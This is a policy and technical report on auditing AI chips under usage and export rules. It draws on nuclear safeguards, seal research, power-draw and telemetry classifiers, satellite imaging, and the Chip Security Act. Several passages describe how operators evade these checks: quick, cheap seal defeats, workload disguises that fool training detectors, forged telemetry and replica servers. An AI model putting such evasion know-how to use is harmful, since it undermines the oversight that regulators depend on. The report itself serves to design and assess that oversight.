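The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear inventories that states have sometimes wanted to falsify. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, and also use seals and cameras. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

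Similar accounts would be simpler for AI chips, because inspectors can count chips one by one, while much nuclear material is powder or liquid that they have to weigh and sample. Suppose a site starts the year with 1,000 chips, receives 60, sends 35 elsewhere and destroys 10. It should have 1,015 left. If inspectors count 1,003, the operator has to account for the other 12. Baker suggests that sites hold every chip for a minimum period before shipping it, so that operators can't claim a missing chip has just left.

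Inspectors also need to arrive before an operator can hide anything. Under the IAEA's older agreements, states could have 24 hours' notice of certain inspections. The Additional Protocol, a stronger type of agreement, cut this to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours would probably be too short to move 1,000 chips out of a data centre unnoticed, and nobody could undo physical changes to a chip's circuits in that time. But an operator could reinstall approved firmware and restart the chips. Inspectors could make swaps harder by choosing which serial numbers to check only after they arrive, and Baker suggests that they watch the exits and search rooms that supposedly contain no chips.

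The IAEA's best-known failure was at undeclared facilities. Its inspections concentrated on declared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite these inspections. Baker found four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigation in three of them, and the IAEA's routine procedures were not the main reason in any.

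Governments responded to the Iraqi case by strengthening the system. According to Baker, the strongest version has had no known major failures. That is encouraging, but only a few states are known to have tried to cheat under it, and the known failures would not include a violation that went undetected.

### How often do seals fail?

Nuclear inspectors rely partly on tamper-evident seals, and the standard that Ansari recommends for AI chips would require something similar. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated all 244 kinds of seal it tested, including seals in nuclear use, with tools that almost anyone could get. Defeating a seal means opening and resealing it, or replacing it with a fake, without an inspector noticing.

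| Fastest attack on each seal | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

At the median speed, one practised person could defeat the seals on all 1,000 chips at a site in about 12 hours. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the attack.

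These results show that a skilled attacker can beat each seal, but they don't measure how often inspectors miss tampering in practice, so they don't give a value for *d*. The evidence that the attacks would fool inspectors is also uneven. For only 7% of its 393 attacks, the team ran blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors and proved that the attack would fool them. For 34%, no user was available and the team relied on its own judgement.

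Better inspection would help. Johnston says that 60% of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals, and that inspectors need to practise on sample seals that have been attacked. But in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia could not identify any technology that would reveal the tampering in about 15% of 289 successful attacks.

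Johnston and Garcia also describe a trade-off between missing real tampering and accusing honest people. If a test wrongly fails one in 1,000 untampered chips, testing 300 of them has a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation. They accept a high rate of false alarms where a reliable forensic examination can follow. That approach would suit AI chips, because inspectors could flag chips readily on site and leave the verdict to a laboratory.

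A regulator could estimate *d* by secretly including chips known to be tampered with among those its inspectors check. If the inspectors caught 14 of 20, *d* would be about 70%, and 300 inspections that found no tampering would put the evasion rate below about 1.4%. The trial would have to use ordinary inspectors on an ordinary day, because Johnston and Garcia found that managers tend to send their best people to such tests. It would also cover only the kinds of tampering that the regulator had thought of.

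Johnston proposes a better seal, which stores information showing that nobody has tampered with it and erases that information when somebody does. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide that evidence. With Johnston's seal, the attacker would have to recreate the erased information. The enclosures that Petrie and Aarne describe work the same way when they wipe a chip's keys.

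### What an inspector could examine

An inspection can be anything from a glance at a label to taking the chip apart, and the choice determines *d*.

| Check | What it could find | What it could miss | Burden on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A missing chip | A replica or a moved label | Minutes |
| Switching it on and requesting attestation | A replica, unapproved firmware | Altered circuits, a stolen key | A short interruption |
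| Seal or enclosure | A clumsy break-in | A skilled one | Minutes, or longer if the server has to come out |
| Laboratory scan | Altered circuits | Changes too small for the scan | The chip is away for days or weeks |
| Taking the chip apart | Smaller changes to the circuits | Firmware that the operator has since replaced | The loss of the chip |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends using serial numbers to screen chips and attestation from powered-on chips to confirm what they are. It also recommends that inspectors check labels for tampering and verify the identity of company representatives. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

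Live video would be cheaper than travelling, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as less effective because operators could stage the scene or use AI to generate it. An auditor can make such deception harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Video still can't show whether someone has altered a chip's circuits.

In another of their proposals, the regulator picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. This is meant to confirm which country the chips are in, but the regulator could also send some of them to a laboratory. Staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped identifiers, and the physical fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested might help.

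Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small. They cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, owners of the fleet of 100,000 would already replace 450 chips a year. Recalling 299 chips for inspection would add about two thirds to that work, more than the "small fraction" the paper predicts, but would affect only 0.3% of the fleet. The regulator could lend owners replacements while the chips were away.

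Taking chips apart would cost more. If each chip is worth $30,000, destroying 299 chips from a fleet worth $3 billion would cost about $9 million, before any laboratory fees. A regulator might do this once for each design or production batch, and use cheaper tests for routine inspections.

The laboratory wouldn't have to examine every circuit to find tampering, because an attacker has to disable most of the 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's design to escape the usage allowance. If at least half of a chip's blocks were disabled and the laboratory examined ten at random, the chance that all ten would be intact is at most about one in 1,000. This inspection would find only physical changes, not forged licences.

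### Why the regulator needs a complete list

A random sample describes only the chips on the list it was drawn from, so the list has to include every chip the rule covers. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing from the regulator's register. If 300 randomly chosen registered chips all passed a test that never misses a violation, the regulator could conclude that fewer than about 1% of the 95,000 registered chips, or 950, were escaping the rule. But if all the unregistered chips were escaping too, the true total could be almost 6,000, or about 6% of all the chips.

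The United States doesn't have such a list. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the country's export controls, has records of how many chips exporters have shipped and to whom, but those records don't show what is at each site now. Only one group of approved data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners, though it might miss chips that foreign companies have resold.

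Without a list, inspectors can still notice large discrepancies. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and its only building has room for 2,000, the regulator has good reason to investigate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain-of-custody register, which records who is responsible for each chip, and argues that random audits of it would probably be enough to catch diversion because a frontier training run needs so many chips. That seems reasonable for large-scale diversion, but much less so for a violation involving 32 chips.

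The best place to start a register is the factory, before any chip has an owner with a reason to hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests registering the key production facilities, and Baker would have inspectors monitor the factories' output and purchases of materials. Afterwards, inspectors should choose chips from the register and ask to see them, which reveals missing ones, and choose chips from the racks and look them up, which reveals unregistered ones. If 300 random chips from the racks were all on the register, no more than about 1% of the chips in those rooms would be unregistered. Neither check would find chips in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

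## Can evasion be detected from outside the chip?

In spring 2013, engineers at West Virginia University attached measuring equipment to the exhausts of three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both passed the official laboratory test, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043.

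These two cars were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Their software recognised the official test and fully controlled pollution only during it. Regulators' routine checks had missed this. The group that paid the researchers wanted to show European lawmakers that clean diesel cars were feasible, so the researchers weren't looking for cheating. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

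The equipment measured the pollution that the law limits, so the researchers didn't need to see or understand the software. An outside measurement can show that an internal rule has failed, but not why. A timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), shows that Volkswagen's engineers admitted using a "defeat device" in September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report. The third car, a BMW X5 according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations*, met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills. Anyone who had measured only the hilly route might have suspected BMW of cheating too.

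AI chips are harder to test this way than cars. Testing two cars was enough to expose Volkswagen because the company had put the same kind of software in many others, but an operator might tamper only with its own chips, and testing other operators' chips wouldn't reveal that. A regulator also can't measure computation directly from outside the chip, so it has to measure things that usually accompany computation, such as electricity use.

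### How much electricity a site uses

A regulator could clamp its own meter around a data centre's supply cable. The meter would be most useful for checking the usage allowance. If a site still draws full power after its licences have run out, somebody has probably defeated the rule, although the operator might be using the power for other equipment.

Small violations are much harder to see. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 MW, so 32 chips account for roughly 3% of the load, and a hot day could change the power used for cooling by as much. The meter also can't detect a switch from approved to forbidden work that uses the same power, as in the earlier example of a 1% diversion. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a given power record. The same researchers concede in a companion paper that this limit is weak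 against an operator who is trying to cheat.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Another approach is to recognise the type of work from its pattern. Ansari writes that classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari's source is *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a policy paper that describes this as accuracy "at distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures." That paper cites *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022).

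The original experiment used 3,430 jobs from a supercomputer at MIT, and the classifier had to work out which kind of neural network each job was training. All of the jobs were AI training (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*), so the experiment didn't test Ansari's question of whether a program can tell AI training from other work. The readings also came from the chips' own sensors, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

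In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA chip and recorded nine basic readings, such as power and temperature, once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. They then developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. Attackers who could study the classifier's workings evaded it up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar disguises, it caught 43–87% of those it hadn't seen before.

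The method's false-alarm rate was about 3%. If that rate held for ordinary customers' work, checking 100,000 compliant chips once each would wrongly flag about 3,000. The method also relies on readings that an operator can forge on today's chips, so it doesn't yet provide a check from outside the chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. For the fourth, they trained only a small add-on to the model and scattered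 the updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule that detected the brief dip in power during each update raised the rate to at least 98%. However, these results come from a single chip, and the fleet would need 100,000 probes.

### The rhythm of a training run

One meter per building would be far more practical. When many chips train a model together, they all compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power consumption rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take only two readings a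 second.

Only one of eight disguises worked well. It varied greatly how much work the chips did between pauses. Its strongest version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods without slowing the chips. But the model learned less from each calculation, and in a small experiment the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

A regulator would watch a site for longer than five minutes, and testing each five-minute period separately at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added up the evidence from many periods and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely for an honest site. This method caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per site per day, 100 honest sites would still produce around 37 false alarms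 a year.

The detector recognises a repeating schedule, so it can mistake other work for training. Using a finished model to process millions of documents in batches could produce a similar rhythm, and so could some scientific programs. The detector will also pick up any training that the rules allow at the site. A large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm. Operators may install one for innocent reasons, since these swings in demand are also a problem for the electricity grid. The regulator could then put its meter between the battery and the chips.

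All of this evidence comes from simulations, and nobody has yet tried the detector on a real data centre. It is still the most promising outside method for a known site, because the operator can't change the readings with software and the only disguise that worked was expensive.

### Heat and satellite images

Satellites help detect a different kind of evasion, in which chips are kept in a building the regulator doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detection gets harder as the site gets smaller.

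| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling visible from above | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Other data centres, some industrial plants |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container | Equipment on 43% of US commercial buildings |

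One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below that size. Each of the 100 sites in the example fleet would draw only about 1 MW, so an undeclared site of that size could easily go unnoticed. Electricity companies' records have a similar limit. A constant 10 MW load stands out, but even that might belong to a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified.

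Infrared images add information about activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay at a steady temperature all day because their chips never stop, but warns that satellites probably can't tell AI data centres from other data centres. The company SatVu says its thermal images show activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. These images might show that a site was still running after the regulator had refused to renew any of its licences, but they wouldn't reveal a few unlocked chips among thousands of licensed ones.

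An operator could also hide the data center underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could train a model there on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Heat would reveal such a site only in very shallow or calm water. Satellites would be more likely to spot the construction work.

### Network traffic

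Traffic between buildings could expose a breach of the connection limit, because clusters that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates. A regulator that saw large, regular transfers between supposedly separate pods would have a reason to investigate. But backups, copies of training data and a finished model spread over several sites can also produce heavy traffic, and encryption would prevent the regulator from reading the contents to distinguish these from joint training.

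Monitoring traffic outside the building doesn't help if the whole training run fits inside it. The regulator would then need to tap the cables between the chips, which has the technical problems described earlier. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was harder to disguise than training on one, partly because of how the chips exchange data. They detected at least 99.6% of attempts to disguise multi-chip training.

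### Sales and shipping records

A chip leaves a paper trail before anyone switches it on. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to look for NVIDIA chips that had reached China despite US export controls. It combined three kinds of evidence:

- **Chinese government records** showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without the usual credentials.
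- **Trade data from Asia** revealed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **Company records** raised questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a reason to investigate Megaspeed, but it doesn't show that the company diverted any chips.

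The investigators needed no access to a chip or data centre, and they could name particular buyers and routes. But they found only a tiny part of the trade. The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 440 chips, or 0.1% of the 450,000 in the earlier estimate of smuggling into China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Chips that a smuggler described as ordinary computer parts wouldn't be counted.

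Honest trade can look suspicious in these records. A dealer may lawfully re-export a chip, return it for repair or enter the wrong model number on a form. The records can suggest that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be, but they can't show whether it still enforces its rule.

Production totals give a rough idea of how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is ten times the size of the example fleet.

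A regulator might discover a class break by watching second-hand markets. If someone learned to unlock a popular chip, unlocked ones would probably sell for more than locked ones, and advertisements could reach the regulator, as they did with the modified mining cards. Fraudsters might also advertise unlocked chips that don't exist, so the regulator would have to buy one and test it. Watching the market would miss a developer that unlocked chips only for its own use, because that developer wouldn't be selling any.

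### People who know

An employee can report things that no meter would detect, such as a stolen signing key or a forged licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but says how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about an evasion has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, if 50 people know, but only about 10% if five do. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a secret building, which needs construction workers and technicians, than a class break that two or three engineers keep to themselves. An angry former employee might make a false accusation, and an honest one might mistake an authorised test for a violation.

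### Models that should have been impossible to train

A published model is probably the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's exhaust, because it is the result the rule was meant to limit. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Two of these are for running the model forward, and four are for working out how to improve it.

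Suppose a company releases a model with 500 billion parameters, all of them used for every token, and says that it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The training would have taken

6 × (500 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

If the company had licences for 5,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the chips could have done at most 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would have done about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company must have used other computing power or misdescribed its model.

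That doesn't prove it broke the rule. It may have rented chips abroad or started from somebody else's model. Most leading developers don't publish their models' size, so outsiders would have to guess how much computing a model took from how well it performs. Those guesses become less reliable as algorithms improve, because later models can do the same work with less training. An operator can also avoid the comparison by keeping its model secret.

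### Combining weak signals

None of these signals is good enough to convict an operator, but several together can be much stronger than one. Suppose a regulator is watching 10,000 data centres, and 100 of them are hiding a forbidden project. It has three alarms, with invented detection and false-alarm rates:

| Alarm | Chance of going off at a site hiding a project | Chance of going off at an honest site |
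|---|---|---|
| Power rhythm | 60% | 5% |
| Unusual traffic | 40% | 10% |
| Suspicious purchases | 30% | 6% |

The power alarm alone would go off at 60 guilty sites and 495 honest ones, so only 11% of the sites it flagged would be guilty. If the alarms are independent, the chance of all three going off is found by multiplying the rates:

- Guilty sites: 100 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.30 ≈ 7
- Honest sites: 9,900 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.06 ≈ 3

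About 71% of the sites with all three alarms are therefore guilty. The regulator has to decide how many alarms should trigger an inspection:

| Alarms required | Guilty sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83 | 1,943 | 4% |
| At least two | 40 | 133 | 23% |
| All three | 7 | 3 | 71% |

Two alarms seem enough to justify a visit, since 173 inspections would find 40 of the 100 projects, but they would not justify a fine, because most of the flagged sites are honest. Waiting for all three alarms would protect honest operators but miss 93 projects.

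These figures hold only if the alarms are independent, which they often won't be. An honest site running a finished model on a large batch of documents could set off both the power alarm and the traffic alarm. If the traffic alarm also goes off in 80% of false power alarms, all three alarms will go off at about 24 honest sites instead of three, and only 23% of the sites with three alarms will be guilty, instead of 71%.

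Detection methods can also all miss evasion for the same reason. Moving a project to a small site with its own generator removes it from the electricity company's records and makes it harder to see from space. A small site also needs fewer purchases and fewer staff who might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes its six layers of verification, which include chip security, power sensors and whistleblowers, as "largely independent". That seems right for a power sensor and a whistleblower at a known site, but less so for methods of finding a hidden site.

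Repeating one measurement also fails to expose some evasion. The power detector detected the strongest disguise in 27% of five-minute periods on average, but the rate varied widely between runs. Some runs had a rhythm that it detected in only 1–7% of periods. For 25 of the 200 runs that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the evidence didn't build up over time at all, so another week of watching with the same detector wouldn't have helped.

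### What else the signals reveal

The measurements that expose evasion also reveal information about honest operators. The MIT classifier could tell what kind of network a chip was training from sensor readings alone, and a developer may consider that a trade secret. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements to reconstruct a model's design and weights. A slow meter for the whole building should reveal much less than their probe, which takes ten million readings a second, so a regulator that only wants to detect training has good reason to choose the meter.

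Watching people is more intrusive. Proposals for finding hidden projects include interviewing staff and monitoring where AI researchers work, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology. With attestation, an operator knows when the regulator has asked for information, but it may never learn that someone has studied its customs records or taken satellite photos of its buildings.

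## What audit methods have lawmakers, chip makers and researchers proposed?

Most of the checks described so far come from research papers or other industries, but the US Congress is close to requiring one kind for AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that the advanced chips they export have not gone to forbidden countries, chiefly China. The bill covers a chip's location, not whether a rule inside it still works, but the debate over it has raised questions that any audit of AI chips would face, such as who should do the checking and how capable cheaters are likely to be.

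### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching one in the House. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the original version set a 180-day deadline and did not specify how makers should track their chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder a week earlier had given the effort new urgency.

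*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. The text lists about four options, including periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved address and location checks over the network. Commerce needs to choose only one, so it could require location checks without ever sending an inspector.

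The verification only has to be as reliable as is practicable, using techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. That wording favours software and inspections over methods that need a new chip design. The requirement also seems to leave out chips already abroad, unless someone re-exports or transfers them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that companies would hold the location data and report to the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion. It also quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). Commerce therefore probably couldn't use this law to require the usage allowance, which stops a chip when its licences run out.

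The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the federal government $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

In June 2026, supporters offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), kept the one-year deadline. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled his support on 3 December. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, which was due within days, so the details could change.

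### Why "periodic" does not mean random

A periodic audit is one that happens repeatedly, whether or not the dates are fixed. As Rehman points out, the dates don't have to be random, so an audit on the first Monday of every quarter would qualify.

Suppose inspectors visit a site four times a year on dates that the operator can predict, and the operator wants to send some chips to a forbidden customer for 30 days. It can send them just after one visit and get them back before the next without any risk. If every day instead has the same 4-in-365 chance of a visit, the chance of at least one visit during those 30 days is

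1 − (361/365)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 28%

For a 90-day absence, it would be about 63%. The average number of visits is the same, so the extra deterrence costs almost nothing.

If the chips have been permanently removed, even a predictable audit should find empty racks, but the operator will know when to fill them with replicas. In the Super Micro case, the smugglers allegedly had replica servers ready for the auditors. Random audit dates help prevent this only if the notice is short, because an operator with two weeks' warning can bring in replicas for any date.

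The Commerce Department could use its own regulations to require audits on random dates, at short notice and of randomly chosen chips, since nothing in the provisions Rehman quotes forbids this.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

The network option relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains why its supporters prefer it to GPS: satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and attackers can fake them. A check on one chip works like this:

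1. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known location, sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance between the server and the chip.

For a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the limit at the speed of light is

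300,000 km/s × 0.020 s / 2 = 3,000 km

Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so if the signal went entirely through ordinary fibre, the limit would be about 2,000 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a 20-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Hong Kong under the fibre limit but not under the speed-of-light limit. A cautious regulator would use the longer limit, because radio links can carry signals faster than glass fibre. The reply would then have to arrive within about 17 milliseconds to rule out Hong Kong.

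An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive before light could have covered the distance, so a delay can only make the chip look further away. This is also true of innocent delays, such as those from a busy network or the time the chip takes to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance the chip could be from the server. Because delays can't make a reply too fast, the server can send many requests and keep the fastest reply. The server also needs to be fairly close to the chip, so the method requires many servers.

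The location check finds whatever holds the key, which may be a decoy rather than the chip. Tee and Happel's physical fingerprints are meant to solve this problem. A location check also can't show that a chip still complies with a local rule, because an unlocked chip in the right building would respond just as quickly as a compliant one.

### CSET's assessment

The fullest study of these checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged signal-delay checks and physical inspections the most feasible. They considered signal-delay checks more robust than other ways of locating a chip, and than inventory software, video inspections or mail-in inspections,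 in which the owner sends chips to an inspector. They proposed running the signal-delay checks from a central system and sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

CSET thinks location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that they have significant shortcomings the debate has neglected. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) relays some of them. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so a check can't reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city. A check also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia over the internet, the chips would stay where they were and pass every location check.

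Other estimates give an idea of the money involved, though they cover different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brass and Aarne | Setting up and maintaining several dozen landmark servers | Under $1 million over several years |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cited by Transformer | 100–500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each | $2.5–12.5 million a year |
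| Congressional Budget Office | Federal spending under the March 2026 bill | $12 million over 2026–2031 |

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which made the original case for the method, gives the first of these, and Ansari gives the number of servers. Even if the full cost of the most expensive network were spread over only the fleet of 100,000 chips, it would be $125 per chip a year, less than half a percent of a $30,000 chip's price. None of the three figures includes the cost of inspectors to follow up the leads, which may be the larger expense.

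CSET's most useful recommendation may be to make a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and verifying that it is there, even after several changes of owner. That entity could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (the export-control agency), the chip designers or trusted third parties. According to the researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer, smuggling usually works through a shell company in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. If each owner had to report on its own chips, nobody would be left to report the smuggled ones. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

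CSET would let companies use whichever form of location check they preferred during a testing period, after which the agency would choose a compulsory method. This seems sensible for a technology with little track record against real smugglers, but companies would have no reason to pick the method most likely to expose problems with their sales.

### What NVIDIA offers and what the industry objects to

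On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service described earlier, which had been voluntary. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA will also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA uses server data and communication delays to judge location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

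The service is apparently still optional for other customers. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date or list of chip models, and did not say what happens to a company that refuses. NVIDIA also did not say whether US officials would see the data outside audits. It would need another way to check H100s, which the service's attestation doesn't cover.

The requirement gives customers a commercial reason to cooperate. A vice president at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. But smugglers won't install it on chips they have already diverted. Fleet Intelligence can help find those only if NVIDIA compares the chips that report with the chips it sold to each customer and investigates the difference. The software also runs on the operator's machines, so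 the operator could forge its ordinary readings as described earlier.

NVIDIA's account of smuggling has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, according to Transformer. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that he had seen recent media reports raising questions about the company. It adds that no company can stop smuggling alone. Whether or not Megaspeed diverted chips, a maker that learns of such questions from the press is not in a good position to estimate the evasion rate.

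The Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups raised the industry's main objections in a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer reports that they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation. They also warned that the bill could cost too much without achieving its goals.

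The feasibility objection now looks weak. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that NVIDIA had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. According to Petrie's reading of NVIDIA's documentation, cited by Transformer, the chips already contain the necessary key. Transformer also cites an estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months. Estimates of two to three years are for major changes to a chip's design, which a software check doesn't need. NVIDIA now requires some customers to use a tool of roughly this kind.

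The objection that these checks may not work is stronger. A check can be easy to install and still miss a stolen key or a remote customer, and CSET, which doesn't sell chips, also found serious limits. NVIDIA's remark to Foster was about whether companies could build the tracking, not whether a determined operator could defeat it.

### A system that trusts no chip

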